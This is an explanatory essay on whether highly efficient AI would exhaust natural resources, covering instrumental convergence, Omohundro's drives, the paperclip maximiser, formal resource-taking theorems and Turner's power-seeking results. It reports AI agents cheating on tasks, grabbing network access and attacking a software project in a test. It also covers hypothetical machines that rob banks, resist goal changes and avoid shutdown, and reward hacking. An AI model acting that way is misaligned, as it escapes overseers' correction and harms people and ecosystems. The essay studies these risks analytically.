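# Would Highly Efficient Machines Exhaust Natural Resources? Optimisation and Ecological Destruction

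## What is being asked: efficiency, total use and ecological damage

Whether highly efficient machines would exhaust natural resources is a question in AI safety that draws heavily on environmental economics and ecology. It concerns machines that pursue goals with great skill, including a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. One side argues that such a machine would gain from more matter and energy almost whatever its goal, and would take them from the living world unless the goal gave it a reason not to. Some critics reply that efficient machines need fewer resources per unit of output. Others hold that designers can limit a machine's goals, or that a powerful machine would have its own reasons to leave the Earth alone. The two sides often use the same words, especially "efficient", to mean different things.

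### Agents and what they want

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. People and firms are agents, and a thermostat barely qualifies. Saying that a machine "wants" something means that its choices tend towards that outcome, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Someone who loves being out at sea may save money and take sailing lessons, but would have no reason to do either if they already had a boat and could sail it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced AI, uses the example of a tax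 return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one in, but people with very different aims do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those aims.

Agents also differ in how they choose. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own measure (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and no amount is enough. A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s from "satisfy" and "suffice". For example, a satisficer looking for a flat might sign for the first one under a certain rent and within half an hour of work, while a maximiser would keep viewing flats for as long as one more viewing might improve the result.

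A maximiser with a small goal can still keep using resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, a maximiser could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but so long as using the resources has no downside for the agent and no other action scores higher, it has no reason to stop. A satisficer could stop once it was, say, 99% sure.

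### Output divided by efficiency

Efficiency, in the economic sense, is useful output per unit of resource used. The *Glossary* of the International Resource Panel, a United Nations scientific body, summarises it as "more with less". The U.S. Department of Energy gives a concrete measure, the number of tons of steel that a megawatt-hour of electricity can melt. Energy intensity is the inverse, the number of megawatt-hours used per ton.

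Total use is the whole quantity of a resource consumed. Since efficiency is output divided by total use, rearranging gives an identity, something true by definition:

total use = output ÷ efficiency

Suppose a machine makes 100 parts from 100 kg of metal, and an engineer then doubles its efficiency to two parts per kilogram. The amount of metal it uses after that depends entirely on how many parts it makes.

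| After the improvement | Parts made | Metal used |
|---|---|---|
| The order stays at 100 parts | 100 | 50 kg |
| The order grows to 150 parts | 150 | 75 kg |
| The order grows to 300 parts | 300 | 150 kg |
| As many parts as possible, 100 kg within reach | 200 | 100 kg |
| As many parts as possible, 1,000 kg within reach | 2,000 | 1,000 kg |

Doubling a machine's efficiency halves the metal it needs to fill a fixed order. If the machine instead makes as many parts as it can, it still uses all the metal it can get, but makes more parts from it.

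In general, total use falls only when efficiency grows by a larger factor than output. The International Resource Panel distinguishes relative decoupling, in which resource use grows more slowly than the economy, from absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls while the economy grows. Absolute decoupling requires the value obtained per unit of resource to rise faster than the economy does.

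Efficiency is simple to calculate for one product and one resource, but harder to define beyond that. For a whole economy, the Department of Energy warns, efficiency "is not a meaningful concept", because the output mixes steel with freight and housing. Analysts instead use energy per dollar of national income, which also changes for reasons unrelated to efficiency. If a country shifts from smelting metal to processing food, the figure drops even if no furnace has improved. Within a single factory, a machine might save metal by using more electricity, an example of what the International Resource Panel calls problem shifting. A claim that a machine is efficient therefore means little unless the output and the resource are specified.

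### Exhausting a resource and destroying an ecosystem

"Exhausting natural resources" and "ecological destruction" sound like two names for one disaster, but either can happen without the other.

Copper shows how hard it is to define exhaustion. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as any natural concentration of a material that is worth extracting now or might become so. Reserves are the part worth extracting at the time of the count. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tons. Miners have produced about 712 million tons since then, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tons. Reserves grow as companies develop new deposits and as better technology makes poorer ore worth mining.

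*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a yearly summary for the same agency, puts world mine output at 23 million tons a year. Reserves would last about 43 years at that rate, but they are only part of the copper in the ground. An assessment for 2015 found 1.5 billion tons still in identified deposits and estimated another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. Copper can also be recycled, with scrap providing about 30% of the American supply, and aluminium or optical fibre can replace it in some products. Copper is still finite, but when it runs out depends on price and technique as well as tonnage. A machine with better mining methods would delay exhaustion while opening more ground to mines.

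*Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) sets out rules for a worldwide list of threatened ecosystems. It defines an ecosystem by four elements: a set of species, their physical surroundings, the interactions within and between the two, and the space that holds them. The paper treats an ecosystem as collapsed when it has lost its defining features, no longer sustains its characteristic native species and has been replaced by a different ecosystem.

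Keith and colleagues use the Aral Sea in central Asia as their modern example. From 1911 to 1960 the rivers brought in about as much water as the sea lost to evaporation. Then farmers drew off more and more for irrigation. Keith and colleagues place the collapse somewhere between 1976 and 1989, when most of the native life disappeared. The number of fish species fell from 20 to between 4 and 10, the commercial catch fell from 44,000 tonnes to zero, and the salt content rose from 10 grams per litre to between 14 and 30. Over those years the sea still held between 364 and 763 cubic kilometres of water, roughly a third to seven-tenths of its earlier 1,089. They say the exact date is uncertain, but on any date in their range, the ecosystem collapsed while much of the water remained.

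In the opposite case, a company might mine a small, deep vein of copper ore through a narrow shaft, store the waste rock where nothing can leak, remove the last ton worth extracting and close the shaft. The company would have exhausted the deposit, but the forest above would have lost no species.

### Taking and side effects

The Ok Tedi copper mine opened in the mountains of Papua New Guinea in 1984. UNEP/GRID-Geneva's *OK Tedi Mine*, a page of annotated satellite images, describes the release of 70 million tonnes a year of waste rock and tailings, the ground-up rock left after the metal is extracted. The waste has spread along more than 1,000 km of river, raising the river beds, causing floods and damaging the forest. GRID-Arendal's undated *Ore production and waste generation at Ok Tedi Mine* reports about 1,300 square kilometres of dying forest and warns that the total could reach 2,040.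 The mine's operator, Ok Tedi Mining, acknowledges harm to the rivers and their ecosystems in *Ok Tedi Environmental Impacts*. It expects the mine to run until 2050, so this damage has occurred while there is still copper to extract.

The company mined the copper deliberately, and the loss of the forest was a side effect, meaning a change that is neither the goal nor a necessary means to it. A side effect can be foreseen. According to GRID-Arendal, a half-built dam meant to hold the tailings collapsed in 1984, and the mine went ahead with the river as the only outlet. The death of the fish in the Aral Sea was also a side effect, because the farmers meant to take the water but did not need the fish to die.

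The International Resource Panel treats all environmental harm from economic activity as an unwanted side effect, which it divides into intentional harm, such as habitat loss when people convert land, and unintentional harm, such as a change in soil acidity. In the argument about machines, however, clearing a forest to farm the land counts as taking rather than a side effect, because the farmer needs the land.

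An efficient machine can still damage parts of the world it is indifferent to, meaning those whose state does not affect its measure of value. A mining machine indifferent to rivers might recover every gram of copper from its ore and still tip the waste into the nearest stream, because a tailings dam takes concrete and time to build and a clean river adds nothing to its score. Its efficiency saves copper, but protects the river only where less digging happens to mean less waste, or where someone makes the waste expensive.

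### Two meanings of "efficient"

So far "efficient" has meant wasting little, and some writers on AI use the word that way. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players, and argues that it would try to get the most out of "every joule of energy, every atom". Bostrom similarly writes that better technology would let an agent build with less material and less energy.

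Others use "efficient" to mean something closer to "very capable". Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary player, who will never be able to identify a mistake in its play. An agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, in its estimates as well as its strategies, is "almost surely superintelligent". The definition does not mention energy or materials. One reader of the entry objects that it sets the bar too high for most purposes, since a machine that is smarter than people in only some respects already poses much the same safety problem.

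A machine can have either property without the other. A good heat pump is thrifty but has no strategy. A very capable agent will economise on whatever it treats as scarce, but may waste sunlight if catching more is easier than using it well. This explains part of the dispute. A critic who takes "efficient" to mean thrifty, and pictures a fixed number of parts to be made, rightly concludes that the machine will need less metal. Someone who takes it to mean very capable, and pictures a maximiser, concludes just as correctly that any metal within its reach is at risk. Omohundro's robot both saves energy on each game and seeks more energy to play more games.

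### Four questions

People can agree on every definition and still disagree about what machines would do and how much the Earth could withstand. Whether highly efficient machines would exhaust natural resources depends on four questions.

1. Would the machine want more? That depends on its final goal and on whether it maximises or satisfices. If it only fills orders, the question passes to the people who place them.
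2. Does efficiency cut total use? It does if output grows by a smaller factor than efficiency. But efficiency often makes a service cheaper, so people use more of it, and economists call the share of the expected saving that is lost in this way the rebound effect.
3. Could the Earth bear the result? For living things the relevant limit may arrive long before any stock runs out, as it did in the Aral Sea.
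4. Would the machine have a reason to spare living things? It might value them for their own sake, or it might find them useful, and a reason based on usefulness lasts only as long as the usefulness does.

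## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

For decades, writers on AI have told stories in which a machine consumes the Earth to complete a harmless-sounding task. In one of the oldest, someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine finds that its computers are too slow and turns the rest of the planet into better ones. The story is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, although *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an undated wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, credits him only "possibly".

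A version about chess has a clearer origin. A page on the Longterm Wiki quotes the engineer Eric Drexler recalling a conversation with Minsky in about 1990. Minsky remarked that an infant learns to talk as a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people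 had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. The communities announced "full confidence" in the proof.

Minsky's story does not really depend on how hard the problem is. The Lean and Mathlib communities had a standard of proof and were satisfied once the work met it, which did not require using up a planet's resources. For a maximiser told to make the proof as certain as possible, no level of certainty would be enough. It could always build another computer and check again, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

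In the best-known example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, with no limit on the number. It converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, since with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. Just before this passage, Bostrom lists environmental destruction among the problems that a superintelligence could eliminate. Depending on its goal, it could apply the same abilities to saving the biosphere or using it up. But the paperclip machine is a single example, so it can't establish that most other goals would have the same result.

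### Omohundro's two drives

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives. He uses the word to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", not cravings.

One drive is to acquire resources. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* quotes Omohundro as saying, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) adds that a system would have no built-in concern about whom it hurt in getting them. Omohundro (2007) had warned that this drive "promotes rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

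Omohundro illustrates the argument with a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It would want resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from claiming them first. That gives it a reason to explore, including in space, where most matter and energy are. If someone else already owned a resource, the robot could trade for it or steal it, whichever served its chess better. Omohundro also thinks the drive to acquire resources could be benign, since it would give the robot a reason to develop new sources such as fusion.

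The other drive is towards efficiency. If the robot finds a better way of searching through possible moves, it uses resources on the discovery once and benefits for the rest of its working life, so it should look for such improvements as early as it can. It should also follow Omohundro's resource balance principle, under which the last unit of a resource given to each part of the system should add the same amount of expected value. If one more kilowatt-hour spent on looking ahead would win the robot three games, while one more spent on reviewing old games would win it one, it should shift power from reviewing to looking ahead until an extra kilowatt-hour would win the same number of games in either use.

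Omohundro applies the principle to the parts of a system, but it extends naturally to the choice between the two drives. The robot could spend a spare day improving its algorithm or building a solar farm, and it would do whichever added more wins. At first, improving the algorithm might add far more wins for the same effort, so a new maximiser could spend a long time improving itself while using few resources. As the easy improvements ran out, building would become the better use of a day. Low resource use early on is therefore weak evidence that a machine will continue to use little.

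### Why the drives do not cancel

If the robot had only a fixed number of games to win, greater efficiency would reduce its need for energy, just as it reduced the metal needed for a fixed order of parts. For a maximiser, the number of wins is

wins = efficiency × energy

with efficiency measured in wins per unit of energy. Doubling either factor doubles the wins, and having doubled one is no reason to leave the other alone. The equation also gives the worth of one more unit of energy, which is simply the efficiency. At one win per 25 units, another 1,000 units are worth 40 wins. Once the robot has doubled its efficiency, the same 1,000 units are worth 80.

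That can determine whether the robot clears a forest. Suppose it could get 1,000 units of energy by clearing a hectare, and its designers, to protect forests, subtract 50 wins from its score for every hectare it clears. At the lower efficiency, the robot would gain 40 wins and lose 50 by clearing a hectare, so it leaves the trees standing. At the higher efficiency, it would gain 80 and lose 50, so it clears the forest even though the penalty hasn't changed.

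If a chess-playing machine uses up only energy in getting more energy, its efficiency at chess makes no difference to whether it should do so. Using 300 units to obtain 1,000 leaves a good player and a poor one with the same net gain of 700. Better extraction methods do matter. A deposit that holds 1,000 units and takes 1,200 to exploit is useless as a source of energy, but it becomes worth exploiting if a new technique reduces the energy required to 900.

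The calculation so far counts every win as equal to the last. Many goals have diminishing returns, and for those the worth of one more unit of energy is

efficiency × value of one more win at the present total

Greater efficiency produces more wins per unit of energy, but it also raises the total number of wins, which makes each further win worth less. If value grows as the logarithm of wins, these effects cancel exactly, and the value of another unit of energy stays the same. If value levels off faster than that, as it does for an agent trying to gain the last fraction of a percent of certainty, greater efficiency makes further energy less valuable, but still worth something. Such an agent would still take resources that required almost no effort to acquire, but would leave those that required a lot.

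Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might well be able to acquire extra resources with almost no effort. With mature technology, it could build one self-reproducing spacecraft and reach much of the observable universe from a single launch, so even a slight gain would make the launch worthwhile. *The Superintelligent Will* lists better technology and more resources as separate instrumental goals, and argues that better technology makes resources more valuable, because the value of matter depends on what an agent can make from it. An agent with mature technology could use basic matter and energy for almost any purpose, including backup copies, defences and faster computation. Bostrom applies this even to an agent that cares only about one small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still use outside matter to build defences for that region, or computers to plan how to use it.

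### From resources to ecological destruction

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis states that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis covers resources in general. An argument that ends with dead forests needs several more premises:

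1. The machine is a maximiser.
2. However much matter and energy it has, it could score higher with more.
3. It is able to take matter and energy from the living world, and nobody can stop it.
4. Leaving aside any value its goal places on living things, taking them gains the machine more than it costs.
5. Its goal does not give living things enough weight to change that choice.
6. The machine therefore goes on taking from the living world until ecosystems collapse.

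The conclusion follows fairly easily if the other five are true together. Each of them can fail.

**The machine is a maximiser.** Omohundro bases this claim on economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to travel in a circle. According to a well-known theorem, others can exploit flaws like this one in any agent that does not behave as if it maximises the expected value of some measure. Omohundro expects self-improving machines to find such flaws in themselves and repair them when doing so does not take too many resources.

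Bostrom shares much of Omohundro's outlook but doubts that the pressure is so strong. An agent that never meets a cunning bookmaker loses little by having a few inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. The theorem also leaves open what the agent values, so an agent that cared only about keeping forests standing would satisfy it just as well as one that cared only about paperclips.

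Advanced machines might not have goals in the relevant sense. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, sets out both sides. Systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated work, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them unintentionally. But Drexler has argued that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Commercial demand for machines that can carry out long projects by themselves makes goal-pursuing systems look more likely, but a machine can pursue a goal competently without being a maximiser.

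According to Arbital, a goal implies using every available joule if, for any plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Making as many paperclips or diamonds as possible easily meets this condition. Even the seemingly modest goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible meets it, because a machine that was 99.9% sure of success could use the energy of another star to fortify the button and reach 99.99%. A kindly superintelligence building a civilisation of happy people could also use more energy to make that civilisation slightly larger or longer-lived, so seeking resources does not prove that a machine has bad intentions.

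The condition does fail for some goals, and Bales and colleagues note that doing nothing is an obvious case. According to Arbital's entry, an agent with a bounded task and a penalty for affecting the world might use only what the task required. According to the same entry, most simply described goals would not have both features, so engineers would have to build in the limits on purpose, and a failed attempt would leave an agent that still had a reason to acquire resources.

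The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, however, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, points out that the goals of real machines come from human intentions, training material and technical limits, not from a random draw among all possible goals. Instrumental convergence might be true of almost every possible goal and still be irrelevant to the few that companies give their machines. Bales and colleagues accept that defenders of the argument should pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have. The objection weakens any claim that rests on "almost any goal" alone, but it doesn't show that likely goals are safer than average. A goal such as higher profit or more correct proofs has no natural upper limit. Bales and colleagues give the example of a machine that proves theorems, which could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search through possible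 proofs.

**The machine can take what it wants.** Bostrom limits the thesis because an agent may gain little from acquiring resources if it lacks the technology to gather them easily or turn them into something useful. Equally powerful competitors may also have claimed everything already. Bales and colleagues describe several ways in which machines might become powerful enough. They could be far more capable than people, or very numerous, because copying software costs little. People might also hand them control because the machines do useful work. Without such power, a machine has to buy its copper and electricity, and the price gives it a reason to use less.

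**The benefits of taking from the living world outweigh the drawbacks.** Arbital warns that to predict an agent will do something, one has to show that it has no better option, not just that the action would help. Paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would help a traveller get there more than staying at home, but it is a poor plan if the same ticket is available for $400. "Get more resources" is so broad that it is hard to think of a better alternative. "Get them by clearing rainforest" is much narrower, and a capable machine might find that covering a desert with solar panels gives more energy for less effort.

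A better source of resources would often only delay the damage. After it had covered the desert, a machine for which no amount is enough would still clear the forest if the wood or the land were worth the effort. The forest is permanently safe only if clearing it is never worth the effort, or if the machine has some reason to preserve it.

### Thorstad's three claims

Most of the dispute is about whether the machine would have such a reason. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes about power and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but the distinctions apply equally well to resources and ecological collapse. Adapted in that way, they separate three claims that people often run together:

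- Resources would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue resources.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue resources to a catastrophic degree.

Only the last of these claims supports a prediction of disaster, and Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the usual evidence supports only the weaker ones. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, and an action that serves one may conflict with the others. How far an agent will go to get resources also matters. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank for the money, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent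 Systems project at Utrecht University, similarly objects that Omohundro's argument treats the goal as always justifying the means.

For the chess robot, the goal does justify the means, because Omohundro gave it only one goal and no concern for fairness to weigh against getting money. Omohundro concludes that designers should add "prosocial terms" to a machine's goals and that society should back them up with laws. Omohundro and Thorstad agree that strong enough scruples would keep a machine from taking resources unfairly, and that a machine with none would go ahead. They disagree about how likely people are to build a machine without scruples.

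There is some evidence that AI agents already pursue general-purpose resources without being told to. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an incident in OpenAI's tests. Over 1,200 agents had received tasks that mistakenly had no legitimate solution, and they set up their own message board to coordinate their cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said afterwards that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful. But the resource in this case was bandwidth, and wanting more of it is very different from being willing to exhaust natural resources.

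### How misaligned would a machine have to be?

Defenders of the argument often try to bridge that gap by predicting that people will build misaligned machines, whose goals people would not endorse. Thorstad replies that misalignment need not be extreme. A machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To cause a disaster, a machine would have to either give far too little weight to the harm, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or value something else so highly that the amount it could realistically achieve would outweigh the harm, which Thorstad calls rapid swamping.

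The robot in the forest is a small case of swamping, and it raises a difficulty for Thorstad. A penalty equal to 50 wins was enough to protect a hectare while the robot was inefficient, but not after it improved. Whether a machine gives the forest enough weight therefore depends partly on how much it could do with the land. A mild misalignment in a weak machine could become serious in a strong machine with the same values, unless the weight on living things grew with the machine's abilities or worked as a strict prohibition.

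Researchers have documented two ways training can produce the wrong goal. In reward misspecification, developers reward something that only resembles what they want. Thorstad mentions an agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, that learned to put a bucket over its head. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat race but steered in circles because the game awarded points for it. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is fine, but the agent learns a goal that matches it only under training conditions. One agent learned to collect shields when monsters were around and kept collecting them after the monsters had gone.

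The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence making the same kind of error. Asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, it gives everyone alive several tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks this picture is out of date. The misbehaving agents were mostly simple systems, and a system trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge wouldn't need such crude instructions. Language models understand moral considerations well. When Thorstad put Russell's plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also expects training in a wider range of situations to make serious misgeneralisation rarer.

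Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a machine might understand exactly why people object to its plan and carry it out anyway. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had attacked a real software project during a test, even though it often called such attacks harmful when asked about them separately. The incident weakens the evidence from GPT-4o, because a model's answers in conversation may be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a task. It doesn't show that the model had catastrophic goals.

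Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon grant that a machine could be very skilled at pursuing an arbitrary goal. But they argue that only a machine with a richer, more general intelligence would threaten humanity, and that such a machine would examine its own goals and try to make them coherent and ethical. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way, and it's unclear why machines would be different.

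Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim that machines with many different goals would permanently disempower humanity. Destroying ecosystems takes much less than that. Ordinary scruples stop most people from robbing banks, which is a serious crime with obvious victims, but they did not stop farmers from diverting the Aral Sea's rivers and killing its fish. The farmers did not have to value their crops unusually highly or wish anyone harm. A machine that cared as much about people and as little about fish as the farmers did would be no more misaligned than they were.

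## Formal models of agents that take resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models choices like the Aral Sea farmers' mathematically and works out when an agent that cares nothing about a place will take resources from it. The paper is partly a response to Omohundro's critics, some of whom expected trade and cooperation to make intelligent machines ethical, while others thought resources were so abundant that a powerful machine would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But the proofs are still useful because they require every assumption to be stated, and the assumptions matter a great deal here.

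### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into n regions. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action moves that region into a new state. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it allocates among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources allocated there, and an action may use up, preserve or produce resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also count technology as a resource, because it makes new actions possible.

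The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a value for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, and U₁ is the value the agent puts on that state. The agent is a maximiser, meaning that it carries out a plan with the highest total value of all the plans its resources allow. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is a constant, which need not be zero. An agent that assigns region i a value of one million whether or not the forest there is standing is as indifferent to the region as one that always assigns it zero.

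A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that returns everything the agent put in and produces new resources as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later repay it. Their formal definition is a little stricter, because no single step may leave the agent with less than it allocated. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

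Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove (Theorem 1) that if an agent is indifferent to region i, and one of its best plans is compatible with a cheap lunch there, then at least one best plan takes resources from that region. They add the cheap lunch to the original plan. The other regions end up exactly as before, and the agent doesn't care what happens to region i, so the new plan has the same total utility. This shows only that taking the resources doesn't make the agent worse off.

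Theorem 2 adds a motive. Let u be the highest score the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b be a plan for those other regions that a compatible cheap lunch in region i would pay for. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

U(b) > u

then every best plan takes resources from region i.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δuᵢ be the gap between the highest and lowest values it could put on region i. If

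U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

then every best plan still takes resources from region i, because the agent gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

These results are weaker than they look, because an agent "takes resources" in this sense if even one of its actions in the region yields something new. Gathering fallen branches and felling the forest both count. Theorem 3 also does not guarantee safety when the inequality fails, since an agent that valued a region highly might still take from it if it could do so without spoiling what it valued.

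### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world, the Bit Universe, to show how much an agent might take. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its score is the number of ones in each region, weighted by how much it values that region.

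Suppose the agent is indifferent to the four bits in region h. Region a has four zeros, and the agent scores one point for each zero it changes to a one.

| What the agent burns | Zeros flipped in a | Bits left in h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Two zeros in a | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| All four bits in h | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the agent spares h, it has to take its fuel from a, and it can't flip the zeros it burns there. It can then score at most 2. Using h raises its score to 4, so it burns all of h.

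Now suppose the agent also gives itself v points if h is intact at the end. Sparing h earns 2 + v and using it earns 4, so the agent spares h only when v is more than 2. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, with u = 2, U(b) = 4 and Δuₕ = v.

Greater efficiency can make h harder to protect, as it did with the chess robot's forest. Suppose region a has eight zeros. At one unit of energy per flip, the agent scores 6 with h and 4 without it, so any v above 2 protects h. If a better technique halves the energy needed, the agent scores 8 with h and 5 without it, so v must be above 3 to protect h.

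Even an agent that cares about a region will leave it as it is only if it values the region's current state or has nothing to gain by changing it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own version, an agent that values h wants ones there, so it burns or flips nearly everything in the region and leaves at most one zero. A machine that valued woodland only for the carbon it stores might similarly replace an old forest with a plantation if the plantation would store more.

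A region may also survive because better fuel is available elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that keeps a one in a region it values only slightly, because it can burn a zero in another region. A forest might likewise survive while there is coal nearby.

### Applying the model to the biosphere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that each square metre of land on Earth receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that plants and other living matter store about 10⁸ joules per average square metre. They think it would be hard to show that a superintelligence couldn't gain a surplus of energy from the biosphere, since people already do. They add that larger supplies in space are not enough to show that the agent would leave the Earth's alone, because it could take both.

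By these figures, all the energy stored in living things equals only ten days of sunlight. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would collect as much in 50 days and keep collecting after that. A machine seeking energy would therefore have far more reason to cover land with panels than to burn wood. Covering the land would be just as bad for the plants underneath as burning them, though deserts might be better sites for the panels.

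The figures also cover only the benefit of stripping the biosphere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not estimate what resources this would take or what else the agent could do with the same equipment. Theorem 2 applies only if the "cheap lunch" uses idle resources. If every robot were more useful elsewhere, the theorem would not show that the agent would send any of them to strip the forest.

The model's assumption that regions are independent is a bigger problem. Events in one region affect another only through the agent's stock of resources, so felling a forest in one region can't silt up a river in the next or change the climate of both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this is not entirely realistic. A real machine with something to protect downstream could have a reason to leave an upstream forest alone, even if it placed no value on the trees themselves.

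A living region might also be worth more to the agent intact than stripped. Suppose an intact h gave the agent a free unit of energy at every step, much as a healthy forest supplies clean water. The agent could collect four units and flip all four zeros without burning a bit. The general model allows for this, because the yield of an action can depend on the state of the region. But the Bit Universe has no such services, and a count of joules per square metre doesn't include them. Theorem 2 does not distinguish between harvesting a region steadily and clearing it, since both yield new resources.

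Finally, the agent knows the consequences of all its actions. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so it can't poison its own water supply or overheat its own processors. Other agents appear only as part of a region, and it can predict their reactions. A real machine that didn't understand how it depended on a wetland might drain it by mistake, or leave it alone to be safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model may say little about which plans a limited machine would find. But they expect a powerful enough machine that roughly maximises its objective to strip the same regions, if it can work out how.

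### What most goals would favour

Theorem 2 concerns an agent whose indifference to a region is already given. Other researchers start without knowing the agent's goal and ask which choices most goals would favour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

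POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that an agent acting perfectly would expect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

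Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by counting the ways to shuffle a set of rewards among states. If an agent can go left to one final state or right to either of two, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to those states in six ways, four of which put the 3 on the right. For any set of rewards, at least as many shuffles favour the side with more options as favour the other side, provided the larger side contains a copy of everything on the smaller. Since an agent that has been shut down stays in one state for ever, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising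 their average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments.

The implications for nature are less clear. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase removes options because it can't be undone, and their results suggest that for most goals it is better not to break it straight away. Driving a species to extinction can't be undone either, so an agent that keeps its options open might hesitate to do it. But clearing a forest could give the agent materials that open up more possibilities than it closes. The theorems imply that most goals favour the action that keeps more options open, but someone still has to work out whether that means clearing the forest or leaving it.

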